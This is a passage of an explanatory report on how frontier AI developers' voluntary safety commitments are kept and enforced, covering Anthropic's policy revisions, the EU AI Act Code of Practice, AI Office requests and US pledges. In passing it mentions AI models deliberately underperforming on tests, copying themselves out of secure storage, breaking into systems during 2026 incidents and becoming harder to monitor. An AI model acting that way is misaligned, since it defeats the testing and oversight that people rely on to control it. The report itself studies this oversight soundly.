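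- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act, but an ambiguous result persuades nobody.
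- Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. GovAI adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

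Critics objected more to what Anthropic had let people believe than to this reasoning. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. A third objection was that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

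They were discussing a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out of its commitments, but said in the comments that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

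The warning Karnofsky points to weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it does not fully explain the timing. The exception applied when a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before anything had tested it. The advantage of acting early is that nobody has to discover during a crisis that the promise was weaker than it looked.

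GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they pointed out that the change gave up a credible signal of danger, because a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect as a pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding the risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange.

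Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since April 2026, its policy had stated explicitly that it remained free to do this, and it is equally free to resume unless one of its narrow promises to delay applies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and in this case the company was willing.

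### Missed deadlines and skipped procedures

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a developer breaking its own rules. The review that found its tests three days late in 2024 also found that Anthropic had replaced some of the tasks it used to test how well models work on their own. It had not updated its policy to reflect the change, although one reading of the policy required it to. Some tests also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these methods can underestimate how dangerous a model is.

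Anthropic said that none of this had created more than minimal risk, that the replacement tasks were better, and that it now tracked the missing methods. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, so it rewrote several of the rules it had not followed.

xAI missed a longer deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. The next version came out on 20 August, and Zhu found no explanation from the company of what had changed.

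Companies also keep promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic, which also decided whether it had met this goal, reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early.

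These cases are too few to show how often developers break their promises, and they may give the wrong impression of who breaks them most. Anthropic's lapses are public because it looked for them and published what it found. A company that never checked would appear to have a better record. Vague wording also hides breaches, and Stelling and colleagues often found it difficult to determine whether a company had kept a commitment. For example, OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold, but it was unclear whether the promise applied when the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold.

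A company can also become less careful without breaking any rule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had documented damage to the rocket seals for years, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Eventually the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that releases without incident reassure AI companies in a similar way. They chose their cases from famous disasters, so the comparison shows how a company could become less careful in this way, but not how often that leads to disaster.

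### Who could notice, and what could they do?

Watchdogs can catch companies rewriting their policies if they save copies. The Midas Project, a non-profit organisation, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that records edits to these policies, including unannounced ones. Checking version numbers is not enough, since Zhu found that by late March 2025 Meta had replaced its February framework with a new file under the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but the replacement left out those that would only match them. Watchdogs can publicise such edits, but they cannot see whether a company's staff ran a test.

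Journalists reach more people, but they depend on someone to point out the story. Several outlets reported the end of Anthropic's pause promise after the company itself announced it. The smaller, unannounced changes in the same revision were much harder to find. The coverage also did not bring the promise back. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which lacks the promise, as current.

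Staff are in the best position to notice a breach. At Anthropic, they can report one to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The board receives a summary every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The company does not have to tell the public. The process covers only breaches of the current policy, so an employee cannot use it to object to a change that the board has approved. Staff can still resign and speak out, and Barkett and colleagues note that safety researchers at several frontier developers have done so, complaining that products came first.

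Outside evaluators could see some of what staff see. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported in September that Anthropic was opening its safety practices to them. This could make breaches much harder to miss, but the access is itself another promise from Anthropic.

Investors can sue over materially false statements in the document that US law requires a company to file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic has filed this document, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But investors have bought a share of the profits, and delaying a model to keep a safety promise may cost them money, so they have a stronger reason to punish a false statement than a weak policy.

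Consumer-protection law applies even if a company has no duty to publish a framework. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, generally claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It could bring a case against a developer that advertised tests it had never run, but would have more difficulty with one that sincerely promised to pause, changed its mind and announced the change. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it.

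## How does the EU's Code of Practice work, and what can be enforced?

The EU's AI Act gives frontier developers legal duties whether or not they have promised anything. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, developers of almost all these models must document each model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of these duties: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing the risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

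The Act does not specify how to do any of this. Legislators wrote it broadly so that it would not become outdated, as Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*, but broad duties leave companies unsure what to do. The EU usually solves this problem with harmonised standards, detailed technical documents from European standards bodies, but these can take years. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Code of July 2025 has twelve commitments. Ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which spells out the duties in Article 55.

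The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Soder and Prović put the number of such models at about 33 in July 2025. The experts who drafted the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Both figures could be right, since one company can have several models. But in a statement accompanying the chapter, the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest it.

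### What a signature is worth

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Some guides make stronger claims. CSET writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", and Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* compares the Code to a safe harbour, a set of practices that protects a company from penalties.

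Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets a developer rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only compliance with the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory that follows every measure in the Code can offer this as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can find the evidence insufficient if, for example, it thinks the company's risk assessment was poor. If the company had followed a harmonised standard instead, the AI Office would have to start by assuming that it had met its duties, as far as the standard covered them. In practice, adherence to the Code should still be strong evidence. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 1 August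 2025, and a regulator would have trouble explaining why it had fined a company for doing what an approved code recommends.

The AI Office enforces the Act rather than the Code, which matters when a signatory breaks a commitment. For example, the Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A signatory that reports on the eighth day has broken its commitment, but to fine it, the Commission would have to show that eight days was an undue delay under the Act. The missed deadline would support its case, since the company accepted five days as reasonable when it signed.

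Signing brought a temporary benefit too. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments or the law if they failed to carry out everything immediately, and would work with those acting in good faith until August 2026. Signing may also reduce a later fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

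### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission looked for people with expertise and no financial interests that could affect their independence. Soder and Prović report that thirteen experts led the work and that more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed through workshops and written comments. Jones Day puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000.

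The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

Companies therefore influenced the Code but did not draft it. This leaves them less control than the EU's 2003 definition of co-regulation allowed, under which recognised parties in a field drafted the agreement themselves. Critics still think companies had too much influence. Wharton reports that privacy advocates and civil society groups complained of weakened protections for transparency and copyright after extensive lobbying by American technology firms and European industry.

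Several changes between the drafts are consistent with this complaint:

- The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still contained key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something specific to check. The third draft dropped them.
- The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments on systemic risk. The final text has ten.
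- Earlier drafts had provisions to protect whistleblowers. The final text refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowing, which Soder and Prović think would probably not protect staff in the United States, where many frontier developers employ most of their researchers.

The number of commitments is weak evidence, because one commitment can contain many duties. Commitment 1 of the final text, for instance, covers writing a framework, applying it, reviewing it and sending it to the AI Office. The change on whistleblowers is more serious. The final text mentions annual reminders of the company's whistleblowing policy and a ban on retaliation only as examples of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like, so a company can argue that it has met the commitment in some other way.

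None of this shows who asked for which change. Developers had a separate channel for their views, since the third draft mentions workshops for them, but the drafters also had to keep within the Act. In their statement, the drafters defended the result as the best framework of its kind in the world. They said it had required "difficult trade-offs" and work within legal constraints, but not which provisions they had traded away. They agreed with their critics that legal protection for whistleblowers was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

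The AI Office now has a secure tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations. The European Commission announced it in a press release of 30 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but secrecy is of limited help if the employer works out who sent the report.

Industry was divided as well. Wharton reports that two trade associations praised the Code's flexibility, while Airbus, BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral asked for a two-year delay to the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the Code.

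### What a signatory must do

Before releasing a model, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which covers much of the same material as the frameworks that developers already publish. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to set out when the company will test, what levels of risk it distinguishes, what safeguards it will need at each level and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

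The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It can change the Framework later without permission, but must include a changelog that describes what changed and why. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the Framework and record every lapse and the reason for it. The Code does not require the company to send this review to the AI Office, so the Office would have to ask for it.

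Developers can leave a great deal out of a changelog, as Zhu's study of silent revisions showed. But the Code also requires signatories to keep their Frameworks "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. If every company loosened its rules at once, accepted practice would get worse, but the AI Office could still hold them to what researchers had shown to be possible.

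Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

The developer then tests the model, using methods that draw out its abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. It must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Testers get access to the version with the fewest safeguards where they need it. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. If a developer cut its tests from six weeks to two days to keep up with a rival, the AI Office could ask why a tenth of the Code's example period was enough.

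The company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people might get round. If the risks are not acceptable, it must reduce them and assess the model again before going ahead with the model's development, release or use.

The Code's security commitment requires signatories to protect an unreleased model from insiders and from outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts senior managers and researchers as possible insiders, so the exception Anthropic made for sophisticated insiders in its own policy in May 2025 would be hard to reconcile with it. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model, but the exemption covers more models as downloadable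 ones improve.

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see what the model did as well as how it scored. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

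The company must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim one without delay. The company does not have to wait for approval in either case. This is the largest difference from Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which an agency had to approve a company's rules before they took effect. The AI Office can object to a Framework or a report, but by then the model may already have millions of users.

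**External evaluation.** The company must also have independent outside experts test the model. These experts may not depend on the company financially, and it must give them adequate time, information and access. External testing is not required if the model is no riskier than an earlier one with an acceptable record, or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the added uncertainty.

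After release, the company must give outside researchers free access unless the same exception for less risky models applies. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI's own framework, by comparison, leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion.

**Responsibility inside the company.** Stelling and colleagues found the most room for improvement in governance, and the Code offers companies a model to copy. A board committee oversees risk, an executive who does not run research or products monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed checklist for this part because its authors thought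 it needed the most clarification.

**Incident reports.** If a model contributes to serious harm, the company must report it within a deadline that depends on the kind of harm:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
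| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, and the company must report a reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof. The Code allows delay only in exceptional circumstances. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting does not count as admitting fault. Companies must also look for incidents, for example by reviewing media reports and making it easy for users to report problems.

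The company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. The AI Office therefore knows far more than journalists or outside watchdogs. In Bovens's terms, the company answers to one powerful forum, the AI Office, and everyone else depends on that forum to ask good questions.

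### Where developers still set their own limits

The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each company divides a risk into tiers based on what a model can do and explains how it will use those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the company's current model has reached.

This part of the Code leaves companies plenty of room in how they set their risk tiers. One company might stop when a model can break into a small firm's network without help. Another might continue until a model can shut down a power grid. Both tiers could be measurable, and both companies would have complied with the wording of this part of the Code. The AI Office could object that the more permissive tier was not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for managing the risk. The resulting dispute would be much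 like the one over "true and fair" accounts.

A signatory must at least justify its risk tiers to the AI Office, including how they keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office can compare that justification with those of the signatory's competitors.

The Code also closes two gaps in the companies' own frameworks. First, it requires risk tiers for all four listed risks, including cyberattacks and manipulation, for which some of those frameworks have no threshold. Second, it makes no exception when a competitor has released a more dangerous model. A signatory may still proceed only if it finds its own model's risk acceptable. It could try to write such an exception into its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why a competitor's release makes its own model safe enough.

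The exception for models no riskier than an earlier one depends on the company's judgement as well. The company chooses the earlier model, and any model released before the Code appeared can qualify if the company knows it well and has no good reason to think it unsafe. The new model must score no higher on quick tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The exception makes sense for small updates, and a developer would struggle to use it for a new model that is clearly the most capable in the world. But a company that wanted to save time could persuade itself that a large update was small.

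Checking what companies report is harder. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as test results and computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Who signed, and what refusal changes

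In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which matters most for severe risks. It must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

According to Wharton, Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, citing "legal uncertainties" and regulatory overreach. It was still absent from the September list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were also absent, although the Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU.

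A company that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its duties under Articles 53 and 55 and faces the same maximum fines. But it loses an accepted way to show compliance, so it has to design its own and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate. Jones Day expects such companies to face a more complex process and perhaps closer scrutiny, and Wharton expects regulators and courts to measure them against the Code anyway.

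Refusing to sign the Code may still be rational. Meta avoids committing to specifics, such as particular deadlines, that a court might decide the Act does not require. It could also benefit if the AI Office is too busy to examine an unfamiliar system closely. A signatory that later stopped following the Code would be in much the same position as Meta. It would still be bound by the Act, so this arrangement constrains a company that walks away more than self-regulation does.

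Signatories have an incentive to present their existing practice as compliant. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covers OpenAI's account of how its safety work matched the Code, published in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. A company's own account cannot establish whether it complies, but the AI Office can test the claims in it. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, meant to help them apply the Code consistently.

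### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them against the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main tools and the articles of the Act that contain them:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91).
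2. It can evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92).
3. It can order a developer to correct a problem (Article 93). If necessary it can restrict a model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. It can impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

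The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Without that penalty, a company with something to hide might choose not to answer. The Commission can first respond to silence with another request and fine the company if that fails too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

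These tools give the AI Office the intermediate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needs, which are stronger than a conversation but milder than taking a model off the market.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. At first, this delay covered the whole frontier, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters gave as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025. The delay matters less now that developers have released much stronger models. But Jones Day found it unclear whether the delay also applies to a new version of an old model, so a company might argue that a recent product is merely an update.

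Companies test their most dangerous models internally before release, sometimes for months. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, signatories promise to manage risks throughout development, but the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A signatory might therefore break its promise during internal tests without breaking the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

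The Commission gets some help finding violations. Besides the tool for whistleblowers, it opened a channel for complaints from companies that build products on another developer's model and think that developer has broken the rules. Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. The Commission did not give them a separate tool for complaints about how a developer assesses a model's systemic risks, though few people outside the industry would have the evidence to make such a complaint.

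### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that have to deal with the AI Office. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

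The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not say which or how many. Mätzler describes these questions, which concern Article 55, as additional, which suggests that some companies received both kinds. The total number of recipients is therefore uncertain.

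The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Not every leading developer received them. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some companies for months. Relying on that contact may be an efficient use of a small staff, but it also means that some companies answer informally, without the legal duty that comes with a formal request.

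On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen mentioned in October were close to those of the August requests, so it is unclear how much of this was new.

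Uuk reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

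### Speed and staffing

Critics think the AI Office is too slow and too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained in autumn 2026 that the office's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In May, he and four other members from different political groups had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

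The EU's AI safety unit has far fewer staff than the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). In September the New York Times put the AI safety unit's staff at about 40. A year earlier, the drafters had wanted that unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act as a whole.

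The drafters were equally concerned about who the staff would be. Frontier developers can pay far more than the Commission, so the drafters recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which used head-hunters, higher pay and faster hiring to attract people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also noticed that AI Office staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The AI Office has since done some of this work, presenting a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at a meeting in November 2026.

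It also takes advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists, and in July 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Advisers can help it interpret a difficult result, but they are less useful for the routine work of reading every report, comparing it with earlier ones and noticing what a company has left out.

Staff also need access to the models. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled in the months before August 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. They could not compel access then but can now. A company can still dispute what kind of access an evaluation needs, though, and a small team may have little time to argue back.

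The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and regular guidance from the AI Office in between. On that schedule, the first review would come around July 2027. Anthropic revises its own policy far more often. Because the Code relies on the state of the art, what it requires can change somewhat without new wording, but only if the AI Office knows what the state of the art is.

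It is early to call the AI Office ineffective. It sent its first requests within 22 days, which was quick for a public authority, and starting with questions fits the approach Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But four months after the powers took effect, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

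## What is a pledge to a government worth without a law?

A company can negotiate its promises with a government and still be regulating itself. Under the EU's 2003 definition, co-regulation starts with a law that sets the goals, and a government-brokered pledge has no such law behind it. Officials may help word the pledge and host the signing, but they have no power to make a company keep it.

Governments have offered frontier developers four arrangements of this kind since 2023. Three are pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The fourth is an American scheme from June 2026 under which companies can let the government review a model before release.

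### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test models before release, partly with outside experts who try to make them misbehave
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
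3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered largely the same issues.

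Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of which had signed in July 2023, each scored at least 60 percent. The other ten companies, nine of which had signed later, averaged at most about 47 percent. We can calculate this limit from the average of 53 percent across all sixteen companies, which gives a total of 848 points. OpenAI scored 83 and the other five Forum members at least 60 each, for a total of at least 383, which leaves at most 465 points for the remaining ten companies.

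Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the other five averaged a little over half the available points. Protecting the weights matters because a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards and ignore all the company's other promises.

The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and security teams have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. A high score doesn't show that the pledge worked, because the leading developers might have hired outside testers anyway, and there was no comparable group of companies that had promised nothing.

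The researchers also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies did under the pledge or to tell the public about it. The wording was often so vague that the researchers could not be sure what a company had to do. More than two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still knew little about how they had carried out their promises. The researchers recommended that future pledges be more specific and require more disclosure. They found that a 2024 pledge to the White House on sexual abuse through fake or stolen images already followed some of this advice.

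### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific pledge to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it could not stay below those thresholds.

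All twelve frameworks on METR's list come from signatories, so by that count 12 of the 20 companies published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit. Magic and Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Nvidia and xAI published theirs in early 2025, most within weeks of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft.

This timing is good evidence that a pledge can change what companies do without a law. Seven companies with no published framework released one shortly before or after the date they had agreed to. Unlike most of the 2023 commitments, the Seoul pledge was to publish a document by a set date, so anyone could check whether a company had done it.

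A standard of quality was much harder to enforce. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, the median score was 18 percent. A company could meet the deadline with a short, vague document, and no government had to accept or reject it. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the signatories missing from METR's list. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code, which also requires a framework.

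No one had the job of comparing later policies with the pledge, either. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two years after it had agreed at Seoul not to proceed if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. It could argue that this change is compatible with the pledge, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Under a code with a regulator, it would have had to make that argument to the regulator.

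### The review before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily share powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public. The government can take up to 30 days to review a model.

This American scheme is stronger than the EU's Code of Practice in one respect, because its review takes place before the model is released. A signatory to the Code can release a model as soon as it has sent its report to the AI Office. Thirty days is also close to the 20 business days the Code gives as an example of enough time for most tests. But a company can decline the American review, or release the model after a worrying result.

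The order left the details to a framework that the administration would write. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official gave no details of its contents. This secrecy is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme because, without a law, a company that breaks its word risks mainly its reputation, and outsiders cannot criticise it for ignoring terms they have never seen.

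The National (2026) reported in June that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, had "not hesitated to take a regulatory approach" to Anthropic, which had resisted pressure to remove protections from its technology.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself create duties for private companies. To compel a developer, a president needs a power that comes from Congress or the Constitution. Some existing laws provide one, such as those that let the government restrict exports of sensitive technology or decide which companies its agencies buy from. In 2023 an executive order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

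Powers like these can delay a model, but using them against one company at a time is a poor substitute for co-regulation. Other developers cannot tell which rule to follow to avoid the same treatment. The government may also want something other than safety. Anthropic, for example, was under pressure to remove protections. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to hold strong sanctions in reserve for breaches of duties that companies knew about in advance.

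### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

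The document runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
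2. **An internal checking team.** It confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
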